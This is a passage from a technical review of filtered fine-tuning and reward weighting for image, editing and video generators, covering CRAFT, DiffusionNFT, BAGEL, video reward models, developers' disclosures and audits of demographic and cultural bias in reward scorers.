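| 500 lowest-scoring | 500 | 31.86 | 1.040 |
| all 2,312 | 1,000 | 32.20 | 0.987 |

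Training on 500 random samples worked almost as well as training on the top 100, and even the 500 worst beat the full set on ImageReward. The full set contains all the others, so the longer training probably contributed to its weak result. The paper's figures also vary between tables by more than the gap between the first two rows, with CRAFT's ImageReward at 1.138 in this table and 1.308 in the main comparison.

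The rewriting may account for much of the gain, because it teaches the generator to treat a short request like an elaborate one. Fine-tuning on unscored images generated from the rewrites would separate this effect from that of selection, but the paper doesn't include such a run. It also reports no FID, which matters because the training made 256 passes through the same 100 pictures (200 steps with 128 images per batch), compared with ten passes for Anil's team.

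According to its abstract, CRAFT trains 11 to 220 times faster than preference optimisation. Those figures cover only fine-tuning, not the 20 GPU hours spent generating and filtering candidates for SDXL. With those hours included, Diffusion-DPO uses about 26 times as much compute as CRAFT on SDXL, but SPO uses only 2.6 times as much. The paper's table of total compute omits SPO, the closest competitor.

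### CRAFT's lower bound

The paper also claims a theoretical link between fine-tuning on selected data and reinforcement learning. For a group of $G$ images that the old model drew for one prompt, the reinforcement learning objective is the average of

$$J(\theta)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\frac{p_\theta(x_i\mid c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_i\mid c)}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of image $x_i$. The theorem says that for small updates $J$ is at least a constant minus the advantage-weighted denoising loss. Reducing that loss would then raise a guaranteed minimum for $J$.

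The proof starts from a standard fact about diffusion models, that the denoising loss gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. With $B_\theta$ for this bound and $\delta_\theta\ge0$ for the gap,

$$\log p_\theta(x_i\mid c)=B_\theta(x_i)+\delta_\theta(x_i)$$

In their appendix, Sun and colleagues then treat the bound as an equality, which drops $\delta_\theta$. This is harmless for an image with a positive advantage, because leaving out $A_i\delta_\theta$ can only make the estimate of $J$ too low. For an image with a negative advantage, it makes the estimate too high, reversing the inequality. Advantages average zero within a group, so every group whose scores differ contains at least one image with a negative advantage.

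Suppose two images have advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, and an update leaves both denoising losses unchanged but widens the second image's gap by 0.1. The second image becomes more likely, so $J$ falls by about 0.05, but its supposed lower bound does not change. A much lower constant would make the inequality hold, but the inequality would then no longer guarantee an improvement.

The theorem does hold when no weight is negative, and filtered fine-tuning meets that condition. Replace $A_i$ with the acceptance probability $a$. Since $u\ge1+\log u$ for any positive $u$,

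$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[a]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{old}}}\!\left[a\Big(1+\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}\Big)\right]\;\ge\;C-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{old}}}\!\big[a\,\ell_\theta\big]$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the denoising loss with the weighting over noise levels that the likelihood bound requires. Training on the kept images therefore raises a lower limit on the share of the generator's images that the selection rule would accept, and this needs no assumption about small updates. CRAFT itself probably stays close to the valid case, because images among the top 100 of 50,000 will rarely score below their own group's average.

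The loss on an image with a weight of $-1$ falls without limit as the network's prediction gets worse, so a method that learns from bad images needs some way to prevent this.

### Adding the rejected images to the loss

DiffusionNFT, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in September 2025, solves the problem by reflection. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the direction predicted by the network that generated the images, and $d=v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}$ the change that training makes to it. Each image has an acceptance probability $r$, and the loss is

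$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[r\,\lVert v_{\text{old}}+\beta d-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v_{\text{old}}-\beta d-v\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $v$ is the usual flow-model target. A good image pulls $d$ towards itself. A bad image pulls the mirror image, $-d$, towards itself and so pushes $d$ away. Both terms are ordinary squared errors with positive weights, so the loss has a minimum. With unlimited data it lies at

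$$d=\frac{2h}{\beta}\,(v_{\text{kept}}-v_{\text{old}})$$

where $h$ is again the chance that the old model would finish the half-denoised image as one the rule accepts. Perfect filtered fine-tuning would give $d=v_{\text{kept}}-v_{\text{old}}$. At $h=0.5$ and $\beta=1$ the two are identical, while $\beta=0.1$, which the team also used, aims ten times as far in the same direction.

On GenEval, DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps, whereas Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is a little misleading because it was measured without guidance; with guidance, the untuned model scores 0.63. In a longer run with five training rewards, the tuned model also beat the guided base model on three held-out scorers, with ImageReward rising from 0.85 to 1.49.

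The most important comparison here is an ablation in which Zheng and colleagues removed the term for rejected images. They report that rewards collapsed "almost instantly", but give no figures for this run. They also note that for language models, in contrast, training on accepted outputs alone remains a strong baseline.

The formulas suggest one possible reason. Suppose that all the generated images share a flaw, such as slight blur, that shifts the training target by $b$. A model trained only on accepted images learns this shift, and each new round adds to it. In DiffusionNFT's loss, $b$ is multiplied by $2h-1$, which is zero when half of the images pass, because the shifts from good and bad images then cancel. A shared flaw is likely because the ablations generated images in ten steps, while the evaluations used 40. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it finds that better samplers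 give better training results.

Unlike the filters that developers normally use, the version that collapsed combined weak selection with constant retraining on its own images. DiffusionNFT accepts an image of average quality half the time. If scores are normally distributed and the rule scales them by their standard deviation, one ideal round raises the average score by 0.68 standard deviations. Keeping the best of four images would raise it by more, and keeping only the best of the 24 drawn for each prompt would raise it by about 1.9. Each round of the collapsing run therefore added little quality, while any flaw the images shared had many chances to build up. The result is more a warning about long loops than about a single strict round.

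### A filter that gained nothing on BAGEL

Chen and colleagues, whose paper was last revised in November 2026, ran a single round. BAGEL generates a short passage of reasoning before each image, and the team trained it on both. The filter kept the 57% of samples that scored above the 0.5 cut-off, while reward weighting used all of them with the steep weights described earlier. A third run gave all the samples equal weight, providing a control that most experiments lack.

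| Training | GenEval | DPG-Bench (long prompts) | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.78 | 84.0 | 0.020 |
| all samples, equal weights | 0.79 | 83.6 | 0.010 |
| samples scoring 0.5 or more | 0.78 | 83.8 | 0.009 |
| all samples, weights on the text loss | 0.79 | 83.8 | 0.057 |
| all samples, weights on the image loss | 0.80 | 83.6 | 0.077 |
| all samples, weights on both losses | 0.83 | 84.4 | 0.189 |

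Eleven evaluations of the base model with different random seeds, in its non-reasoning mode, gave GenEval scores between 0.769 and 0.790. Only the last row is clearly above that range. The filtered run did no better than the control, so in this experiment selecting by score had no measurable benefit on GenEval. Diversity fell by roughly a third in all of these runs, including the control, which suggests that the drop came from training on the model's own images rather than from the selection.

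The cut-off was mild. It made each accepted image only 1.75 times as common as before, for a KL divergence of about 0.56 nats, and an image that scored 0.51 counted as much as one that scored 0.99. The weights averaged 73.9 and peaked at 262, so the best images counted 3.5 times as much as in the control, the same boost that a filter keeping the top 28% would give its images. The weights also favoured higher-scoring images among those above the cut-off. Because scores run from 0 to 1, their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so an image scoring 0.5 had less than 1% of the weight of one scoring 1. The team did not test a filter with a much higher threshold, which would show whether strictness explains the difference.

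Errors in the scorer may also have made the filter less effective. To check their scorer, Chen and colleagues took pairs of images for the same prompt, one judged better than the other, and counted how often each reward model scored the better image higher. GenEval's detector assessed BAGEL's images, people rated images from six other generators, and five annotators judged 300 of the training images.

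| Scorer | GenEval's detector | People, other generators | People, BAGEL's training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore-style scorer | 75.0% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| ImageReward | 63.0% | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| PickScore | 57.7% | 71.8% | 65.1% |
| CLIPScore | 58.9% | 61.6% | 55.3% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 50.7% | 63.0% | 51.7% |
| One annotator, judged by the other four | – | – | 94.4% |

Even the best scorer picked the worse image in a quarter of the pairs. Scorer quality affected the result, since the same weighted training with ImageReward reached only 0.80 on GenEval and 0.040 on text rendering. But the filter and the successful weighted run used the same scorer, so the errors it missed explain the difference between them only if those errors are more common among images scoring just above 0.5 than among those scoring near 1. That seems likely, but the paper doesn't measure it.

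The third possible explanation is an unintended difference in how the losses were scaled. The training code divided the text loss by the sum of the weights but divided the image loss by the number of image tokens. The image loss in the weighted run was therefore around 74 times larger relative to the text loss than in the filtered run, although a cap on the size of each update limited the effect. This alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the run that weighted only the image loss had the same enlarged loss and reached only 0.80. The larger scale may still have helped in combination with the weights on the text, and no run tested equal scales.

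Strictness seems the most probable cause, with smaller contributions from the other two. However, each setting had only one training run, and the filtered run had a longer warm-up than the best weighted run.

The control gives a further warning. The team also trained BAGEL to draw directly, without reasoning. Training on all the images with equal weights raised its text-rendering score from 0.244 to 0.444, and reward weights added only another 0.031. Without the control, selection might have received the credit for the entire improvement. (The figure for the untuned model comes from other researchers' tests with different generation settings, which may explain part of the jump.)

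### Why the four results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the experiments' designs stand side by side.

| Study | What the filter kept | Training pattern | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | best 10 of 100 for each prompt | one round | DDPO, which failed to learn |
| Sun and colleagues | 100 of about 50,000 | one round, many passes | preference optimisation, mostly on older images |
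| Zheng and colleagues | an average image half the time | a long loop | the same method with rejected images |
| Chen and colleagues | 57% of all samples | one round | steep reward weights |

The two filters that worked were stricter than the two that failed. Keeping the best ten of 100 images moves the distribution by about 2.0 nats, while BAGEL's threshold moves it by 0.56. The strict filters were also compared with weaker baselines. DDPO ended below the base model, and Diffusion-DPO learned from Pick-a-Pic images that were often worse than SDXL's own, so CRAFT won partly because its data was better. The base models also differed. Stable Diffusion 2 had many basic mistakes to correct, whereas BAGEL already passed 78% of GenEval's tests.

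Strictness can't be the full explanation, because BAGEL's weighted image loss was also strict but helped little until the text was weighted too. No study has yet compared a strict filter with Flow-GRPO or DiffusionNFT using the same generator, scorer and budget, and an independent judge.

### Where the base model seldom succeeds

Even strict filtering leaves few good images to train on when the base model seldom produces them. SDXL passes about 11% of GenEval's position tests, which ask, for example, for one object to the left of another, and CRAFT raised that only to 14.5%. BAGEL starts at 50%, and Chen and colleagues raised that to 61% with one round of weighted training on BAGEL's own images.

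A shortage of correct images may not be the only reason for the difference. CRAFT's scorers probably couldn't identify the images with objects in the right places, since PickScore and HPSv2 performed at chance in the test by Su and colleagues. The BAGEL team used a scorer that directly checks whether the image matches the prompt, and one of the team's five groups of training prompts was about relative positions.

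Training for many rounds with a scorer that checks positions can improve position accuracy much more. DiffusionNFT reached an overall GenEval score of 0.98 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Because the overall score is an average over six skills, this implies a position score of at least 0.85, although GenEval's detector was also used as the training reward.

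## Evidence from image editing, video and released models

An image-editing model takes a picture and an instruction, such as "make the teapot blue", and has to make that change without altering anything else. A scorer for edits therefore has to compare the edited image with the original, because an edit that looks good still fails if it changes other parts of the picture.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for this task in *EditReward*. They collected 9,557 pictures with instructions and generated candidate edits with six open editing models. Trained annotators rated seven edits of each picture from 1 to 4, once for following the instruction and once for visual quality. The reward model is a vision-language model that takes the original picture, the instruction and the edited picture. On a set of human comparisons of edits, it agreed with people 65.7% of the time, against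 59.6% for GPT-5 and 25.9% for guessing.

### Filtering edits made by GPT-4o

The team then used the scorer to filter training data. Scoring 46,000 examples from ShareGPT-4o-Image, a public dataset of images generated by GPT-4o, took about 2.6 GPU-hours. The team fine-tuned Step1X-Edit, an open editor, on all the examples or on the highest-scoring 30,000, 20,000 or 10,000. GPT-4o rated the results from 0 to 10 on GEdit-Bench, a test with instructions in English and Chinese.

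| Training examples | Following instructions, English | Visual quality, English | Overall, English | Overall, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untuned editor) | 7.131 | 6.998 | 6.444 | 6.983 |
| all 46,000 | 7.349 | 6.893 | 6.780 | 6.583 |
| top 30,000 | 7.632 | 6.890 | 6.962 | 6.888 |
| top 20,000 | 7.854 | 6.931 | 7.086 | 7.001 |
| top 10,000 | 7.690 | 6.866 | 6.938 | 6.987 |

The images came from GPT-4o, so this is distillation, and the run on all 46,000 examples shows the effect of copying GPT-4o without selection. In English, that run raised the overall score by 0.34. Training on only the top 20,000 added another 0.31, so selection accounts for nearly half of the total gain. In Chinese, training on all the examples lowered the score by 0.40, and the best subset only returned it to its starting value. The English gains came entirely from better instruction following, while visual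 quality fell slightly in every run.

A subset of intermediate size worked best. A stricter cut raises the average quality of the examples but leaves fewer of them. Wu and colleagues think that 10,000 examples were too few for the editor to generalise well, and that the weaker examples in the top 30,000 diluted the rest. This trade-off arises because the pool is fixed. Anil and colleagues could select more strictly by generating more candidates for each prompt, but a developer who filters a finished dataset has to drop whole examples. The ranking also compares edits for different instructions, so the cut may have favoured easy instructions.

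The position of the peak is uncertain because the top 10,000 and the top 30,000 differ by only 0.02 in English. The comparison also lacks a run on 20,000 randomly chosen examples. This matters most for the Chinese scores, because if training on these images does harm, training on fewer of them may do less harm regardless of how they are chosen. GPT-4o, the judge, may also favour pictures in its own style, though that would have helped all four tuned editors.

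Newer scorers for edits also guide reinforcement learning. For example, *Trust Your Critic* (2026) describes one 8-billion-parameter scorer for edits and another for generated images, and uses both to train generators on 16 samples per prompt.

### What a video candidate costs

Filtering needs many candidates, and generating each video takes a lot of computation. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) needed about 30 minutes on one GPU to generate a high-resolution (720p) clip with the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, an open video model from Alibaba. That is roughly a thousand times the 1.75 seconds that Bhatnagar measured for an image, though the GPUs may differ. At this rate, the 80,000 candidates in the earlier example would take 40,000 GPU-hours instead of 39. Citing limited computation, Mi's team generated only one clip for each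 starting picture, so they could not choose the best of several.

*Self-Refining Video Sampling* (Jang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) measured what selection achieves for video without any training. The researchers generated four clips of a robot for each prompt and kept the one that Cosmos-Reason1, a vision-language model from NVIDIA, rated least likely to contain an anomaly. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked whether the robot had grasped the object. Selection raised the rate of successful grasps from 79.2% to 84.4% with NVIDIA's generator Cosmos-Predict2.5 and from 77.3% to 80.5% with Wan2.2, a successor to Wan2.1, but generation took four times as long. Doubling the number of sampling steps on Wan2.2 raised the rate further, to 83.1%, and took only twice as long.

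If every prompt had the same chance of success, a judge that always recognised a good grasp would have raised the success rate from 79.2% to more than 99%. Either Cosmos-Reason1 missed many of the better clips or the generator failed every time on some prompts.

### Why motion is hard to score

Every frame of a clip can look right while the motion is wrong, as when a cup slides uphill. To capture such faults, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the scoring model VideoReward on 182,000 comparisons between clips from twelve generators (*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*). Annotators judged visual quality, motion and match to the prompt separately, and the model gives each a score.

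VideoReward samples two frames per second, or one frame in twelve from a clip with 24 frames per second, so it can miss a hand that deforms and recovers between sampled frames. The team found that more frames and higher resolution generally improved accuracy, but both increase the compute needed for scoring.

On pairs of clips from recent generators, VideoReward picked the one with better motion 74.7% of the time. Three other video scorers did so 51.1%, 54.9% and 61.0% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. Scorers can evidently become less accurate as generators improve. VideoScore, the weakest of the three, had an overall accuracy of 71.7% on two-second clips from older generators but 50.2% on clips from the recent ones.

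Mi and colleagues tested how well motion scorers separate good clips from bad ones. VideoReward's motion score was right 78.8% of the time, and VideoPhy, which scores physical plausibility, was right 77.0% of the time. These figures overstate the scorers' accuracy because the team removed borderline clips and set each scorer's cut-off where it did best on the test set. The team's own scorer, trained on clips from the generator Wan2.1, reached about 84% on that generator's clips. It dropped to 74.4% on clips from two other generators, Veo 3 and HunyuanVideo, while a version trained on those generators' clips reached 85.6%. A scorer trained on one generator's faults works less well on another's, so it may also work less well on the same generator once fine-tuning has changed the faults.

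### Preferred clips against preference optimisation

Liu and colleagues used VideoReward to compare three ways of tuning an internal video model. The first trained the model with the ordinary loss on only the preferred clip of each pair, which amounts to filtering out half the clips. The other two were reward weighting and Flow-DPO, which adapts preference optimisation to flow models. The first three columns of scores show the percentage of comparisons in which VideoReward preferred the tuned model's clip to the untuned model's. VBench is a separate set of automatic tests.

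| Training | Visual quality | Motion | Prompt match | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.19 |
| preferred clips only | 51.3 | 65.2 | 52.8 | 82.31 |
| reward weighting | 51.6 | 63.9 | 53.4 | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO | 93.4 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 83.41 |

VideoReward also labelled the training pairs, so the win rates measure the training reward. Both simpler methods scored slightly below the untuned model on VBench, which gives more independent evidence. On a set of prompts with complicated content, however, they won 76.1% and 78.9% of the motion comparisons, against 71.4% for Flow-DPO. Human raters compared only Flow-DPO with the untuned model and did not evaluate the other two methods.

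Choosing one clip of two is weak selection. Suppose that both clips come from the model under training and that the tuned model fits the winners perfectly. Of three independent clips, each is equally likely to be the best, so the winner of a pair beats a fresh clip from the old model two times in three. With $n$ candidates the win rate is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

and reaching Flow-DPO's 93.4% on visual quality would take about 14 candidates. At half an hour per clip, that is seven GPU-hours for every prompt. The calculation is only a guide, because the training pairs seem to have come from other generators and the win rates may compare clips that share the same starting noise.

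Flow-DPO's advantage depended on its settings. One version varied the penalty for departing from the original model according to the noise level. On one prompt set, it won 91% of comparisons on motion but only 28% on prompt match. Its VBench total fell to 80.90, and Liu's team describes the result as reward hacking. Long training with Flow-DPO also damaged the videos, so the team used LoRA.

### Real clips as a baseline

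Mi and colleagues' supervised baseline trained Wan2.1 on about 23,500 real videos of people, without selecting them by reward. A second baseline weighted the loss by VideoReward's motion score. A third back-propagated an image reward through only the first frame, because back-propagating through all 81 frames exhausted the GPU's memory. The team's own method, PRFL, back-propagates a reward from half-denoised clips without turning them into pixels.

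The paper averages eleven scores for each method. Three of them come from the scorer that PRFL used in training, so the last column below leaves those out.

| Training | Average of all 11 scores | Average without the training scorer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| real clips | 84.8 | 83.8 |
| reward weighting | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| reward on the first frame | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| PRFL | 89.6 | 89.6 |

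PRFL leads in both columns, and participants in a user study also preferred its clips. The two simpler methods, real clips and reward weighting, rank in a different order in each column, so the table doesn't firmly establish which is better. Much of the change in the averages comes from one score, the share of clips with noticeable motion. On the team's 100 test prompts, it rose from 22% to 44% with real clips and to 60% with reward weighting. A moving clip counts towards this score even if it shows a person with three arms. On a separate human anatomy test with 120 prompts, the model tuned on real clips scored 84.8, compared with 79.7 for reward weighting and 74.4 for the untuned model.

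### GigaVideo-1 and synthetic clips

In *GigaVideo-1*, Bao, Lv and colleagues (2025) tuned the small, 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 largely on synthetic clips. A language model wrote prompts about things the generator did badly, such as showing two actions in the right order. Several generators, including Wan2.1, Sora and Kling, produced the clips, so the method is partly distillation. About 9,500 clips came from the new prompts and 3,500 from the captions of real videos. A language model then wrote yes-or-no questions about each clip, and a vision-language model scored how well the clip met them. For a few skills, such as camera motion, the team used specialised vision models instead. They weighted each clip's loss in proportion to its score and added a penalty to keep the model close to the real videos.

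The paper's main result is an average gain of about four points across 17 tests in VBench-2.0, from four GPU-hours of training. But that average combines results from a separate training run for each test. A single model trained for all 17 gained 2.2 points, from 52.1 to 54.3, and its score for keeping a scene consistent from different viewpoints fell from 44.6 to 33.6. The four GPU-hours cover only one training run and exclude generating about 13,000 clips.

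Bao's team also compared the weights with a filter. The scores below appear to be for one test, on interactions between people.

| Training | Score | Hours per pass through the data, on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.33 | – |
| all clips, equal weights | 75.67 | 5.75 |
| clips with a positive score, equal weights | 75.00 | 0.90 |
| clips with a positive score, weighted by score | 80.67 | 0.90 |

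The filter removed clips that the scorer had given zero or could not judge reliably. Judging by the training time, it removed about five clips in six. This saved computation but did not measurably improve quality, as the filtered run scored 0.67 points lower. All four scores are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that there were 300 test clips. Each score would then have a sampling error of about 2.5 points, and the 0.67-point difference would amount to two clips.

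The weighted run's lead of 5.7 points is larger, and Chen and colleagues also found that reward weights beat a mild filter on BAGEL. But the weighted loss also included the penalty tied to real videos, so the weights may not explain the whole lead. The team's data tests were erratic too. Clips from the new prompts alone scored 76.33 and clips from real captions alone scored 79.00, but the two together scored 73.66. Adding the real videos raised the score to 80.67.

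People preferred the fully tuned model's clips to the untuned model's in 88.8% of comparisons, with five prompts per test. For camera motion, they preferred the tuned clips 92.5% of the time, although the automatic score for camera motion had not improved. They may have been responding to the general look of the clips.

### What developers disclose

After pretraining, developers usually run a short supervised stage that uses the ordinary loss on a smaller, better set of images. Filtered fine-tuning is one way to build that set. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a consensus that data limits quality at this stage more than model size does.

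Developers' reports describe these images in varying detail. The table covers *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), *NextStep-1* (2025), *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), the Ovis Team's *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), *DreamLite* (2026) and *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026).

| Model | Images in the supervised stage, and their selection | Later stages |
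|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | clear, detailed, photorealistic images; selection with human annotation | preference optimisation, then a smaller amount of reinforcement learning |
| NextStep-1 | image-text pairs that people selected, plus images from other generators | preference optimisation, with 16 candidates per prompt |
| Kandinsky 5.0 | real images | reinforcement learning with a reward model |
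| LongCat-Image (editing) | edits that passed a filter with people in the loop, plus high-quality text-to-image data | preference optimisation on pairs that people labelled |
| Ovis-Image | natural images and a moderate number of synthetic ones; the report does not name the selector | preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning |
| DreamLite | about 500,000 samples with high visual quality and varied captions | back-propagation of rewards, with HPSv3 for text-to-image generation |
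| Compact unified model | "human-AI collaborative curation" | reinforcement learning with several rewards |

People did much of the selecting, and several of the sets include real images or images from other generators. For video, Bao and colleagues describe the supervised stages of Wan2.1 and HunyuanVideo similarly, as further training on large, high-quality datasets that need manual curation. These stages show that developers value selected data, but they are only indirect evidence for training a generator on its own highest-scoring outputs.

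Reward models play a clearer part in the later stages. At Alibaba, the Ovis Team used HPSv3, CLIP, PickScore and other scorers to filter generated images for visual appeal and prompt match. The filtered images made up about 90% of the pool for preference optimisation. For each prompt, the supervised model generated a second image, and the higher-scoring of the two became the preferred one. This selection resembles filtered fine-tuning, but the training loss also uses the rejected image. The team reduced the rejected image's influence whenever it would have made the preferred image worse, because the model otherwise often produced noisy pictures.

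### Why the effect of filtering stays hidden

A supervised stage usually changes several things at once. The compact model's developers switched to carefully curated data, and they also replaced pretraining's focus on medium noise levels with an even spread to improve fine detail. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a supervised stage that combines selected images with new captions, rewritten in several styles and lengths. If the images improve after such a stage, better captions or a different noise schedule may explain part of the improvement.

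More training then follows. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) lists preference optimisation to reduce distortions, a reinforcement learning method to improve prompt match and appearance, and two further methods for realism and clarity, so a benchmark score for the finished model reflects all of them. The Ovis Team reports that supervised fine-tuning substantially improved prompt following and visual appeal, but its text-rendering benchmarks compare the finished model with other developers' models. A control run on randomly chosen images would isolate the effect of selection, but it would take more computation and produce a model that the developer probably doesn't want to release.

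The stages can also depend on one another. To train Kandinsky 5.0's reward model, the developers assumed that real images from the supervised set are better than images generated by the supervised model, which are better than images generated by the pretrained model. The choice of supervised images therefore also affected the reward for the next stage. Changing that choice would change both stages, so even comparing the finished models would not show how much of the difference came from the supervised training itself.

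## Audits of what reward models favour

Benchmarks of a finished generator cannot show which of its traits came from filtering, but anyone can test the reward model used as the filter without training a model. Selection makes any feature that correlates with the score more common, so auditors look for features that correlate with the score but have nothing to do with quality. In the simplest audits, they change one attribute of an image, hold the rest fixed and compare the scores of the two versions.

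It is difficult to change only the attribute being tested. Replacing "man" with "woman" in a prompt, for example, usually changes the pose, clothes and lighting as well. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* comes closest by lightening or darkening only the skin in a picture, by up to 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale. In 210 photographs of real faces, the LAION aesthetic predictor scored the unedited version near the top and gave lower scores to changes in both directions. Editing the background by the same amount lowered the score by about as much, so the predictor was mainly penalising the edit rather than a skin tone. In 54 faces generated by SDXL, however, darker skin raised the score and lighter skin lowered it. This preference was 6.5 times as strong as the slight preference for lighter skin in the real faces. An audit that used only generated faces would therefore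 have found a strong preference for darker skin that does not exist in photographs.

Few attributes can be edited this cleanly. Race, for example, also involves hair and the shape of the face. Most audits therefore compare different pictures and accept some differences beyond the attribute being tested.

### Which real pictures reach 6.5

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, an audit from January 2026, compares existing pictures above and below the LAION predictor's common cut-off of 6.5. The largest set is LAION's own, about 1.2 billion web images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. Only about 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900, reach 6.5. For a list of words about identity, the team measured how the cut-off changes each word's frequency in the captions:

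$$\text{PMI}(w)=\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{score}\ge 6.5)}{P(w)}$$

A positive value means the word is more common among the high scorers than in the whole set. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value on the list and appeared in 15,706 high-scoring captions. The cut-off also favoured captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians, and disfavoured those that mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims. "Gay" appeared in 102 high-scoring captions, "lesbian" in 20 and "non-binary" in none.

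Captions are weak evidence of what a picture shows. "White" and "Latino" have the same value, −0.95, but "white" appears in 9,617 high-scoring captions and must often describe a wall or a dress. Captions that mention Asian or African people did better than those that mention Europeans, but this may only be because people rarely write "European" when captioning a picture of a European.

An older audit, *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), found some of the same exclusions with a different filter. It studied the common practice of keeping web images only if CLIP scores them as matching their captions. The filter was more likely to drop material about LGBTQ+ people, older women and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce in the unfiltered data, and filtering reduced their share further.

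The team behind the LAION audit also scored two art collections, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. These are some of the results:

| Collection and category | Images | Scored 6.5 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiArt, cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 | 11.7% |
| WikiArt, portraits | 14,112 | 693 | 4.9% |
| WikiArt, landscapes | 13,358 | 505 | 3.8% |
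| WikiArt, nude paintings | 1,923 | 3 | 0.2% |
| WikiArt, abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 | 0% |
| Museum, European paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Museum, Asian art | 30,597 | 60 | 0.2% |
| Museum, Islamic art | 13,054 | 0 | 0% |
| Museum, Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0% |

Realistic pictures of streets, people and scenery did best. One of Picasso's 762 pictures passed, compared with 208 of the 214 by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets. Cortès and another street painter, Antoine Blanchard, together made 376 of the pictures that passed, so they probably account for most of the cityscapes' high share.

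The cultural pattern is harder to interpret. None of the museum's African, American and Oceanian works scored 6 or more, though about 80 would have at the rate for the whole collection. But many of these works are objects, and photographs of objects scored badly whatever their origin. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6.5. Among flat pictures, Japanese work did well, and the printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige account for 55 of the museum's 177 passing images.

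The audit describes the advantage for captions about women as a "male gaze". If that description is right, the advantage has little to do with nudity, since nude paintings were among the lowest-scoring genres.

Because of these differences, a single score cut-off for all prompts removes some subjects from the training set. Ranking images within each prompt would do less damage, because at least one picture of an Islamic tile pattern, for example, would always be kept. That picture would still tend to be the most photographic of the candidates.

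### Where the predictor's ratings came from

The team traced the ratings through code repositories, blog posts and an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains how he built the predictor. The contest photographs, about 60% of the training images, came from an English-language site whose members rated them between 2002 and 2012. Each of these photographs has about 210 ratings, while most of the other images have only one.

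Members voted on how well a photograph suited a contest's theme, such as skyscapes, rather than on its beauty in general. Photographs in contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. Voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, but the predictor learned to predict only the average vote, which hides the disagreement.

An early version of Stable Diffusion generated the synthetic images, which 294 AI enthusiasts rated. The 50 most active supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The documentation warns that the participants were mostly Western and that their taste would lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. Another 18 volunteers rated the logos. Schuhmann gave the three sets equal weight because the results suited his taste.

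The predictor's training data consisted mostly of photographs, which is consistent with the high scores it gives to photographic realism. The team did not train another predictor on different people's ratings, which would be necessary to prove the connection. The audit recommends calling the score a measure of photorealism and replacing general "aesthetic" scores with separate measures of individual properties.

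### Scores for matched faces

Abdel Magid and colleagues audited the scorers that developers use on generated images. They gave PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP three collections of matched pictures, in which the people differ in apparent race or gender and the rest stays roughly the same. (Earrings, facial hair and backgrounds sometimes differ too.) The prompts named an occupation or a trait, as in "a photo of a dishonest person". For each scorer and prompt, the team put the scores on a common scale and fitted the model

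$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{race}+\beta_2\,\text{gender}+\beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})+\text{error}$$

If a scorer ignored race and gender, the last three coefficients would be close to zero, but many were not. Occupations produced the largest gender differences, filling an average of 27.4 of the 30 places on each list of the most affected prompts. Men's faces generally scored higher for jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and women's faces for jobs held mostly by women. The only exceptions were a substantial number of mostly female occupations in which men's faces scored higher. The differences were smaller when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces.

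HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest. The order was the same for flattering and unflattering prompts, so a White face scored best as both an "honest" and a "dishonest" person. VQAScore instead followed a stereotype, ranking White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. CLIP usually ranked Black people last, and PickScore showed smaller differences between races.

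These differences would affect which outputs a filter keeps whenever a prompt leaves race or gender open. Among sixteen candidates for "a nurse", those showing women would have an advantage unrelated to how well the generator drew them. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces similar biases from preference data through reward models into tuned video generators.

### Pushing images towards a higher score

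Abdel Magid's team also measured what happens when a program optimises these scores. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator's weights alone and changes the starting noise. The generator $G$ turns noise $\varepsilon$ and prompt $c$ into an image in one step, and the program looks for the noise whose image scores highest:

$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_\varepsilon\;R\big(G(\varepsilon,c),c\big)$$

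It follows the reward's gradient for 100 small steps, with a penalty that keeps the noise close to the usual distribution.

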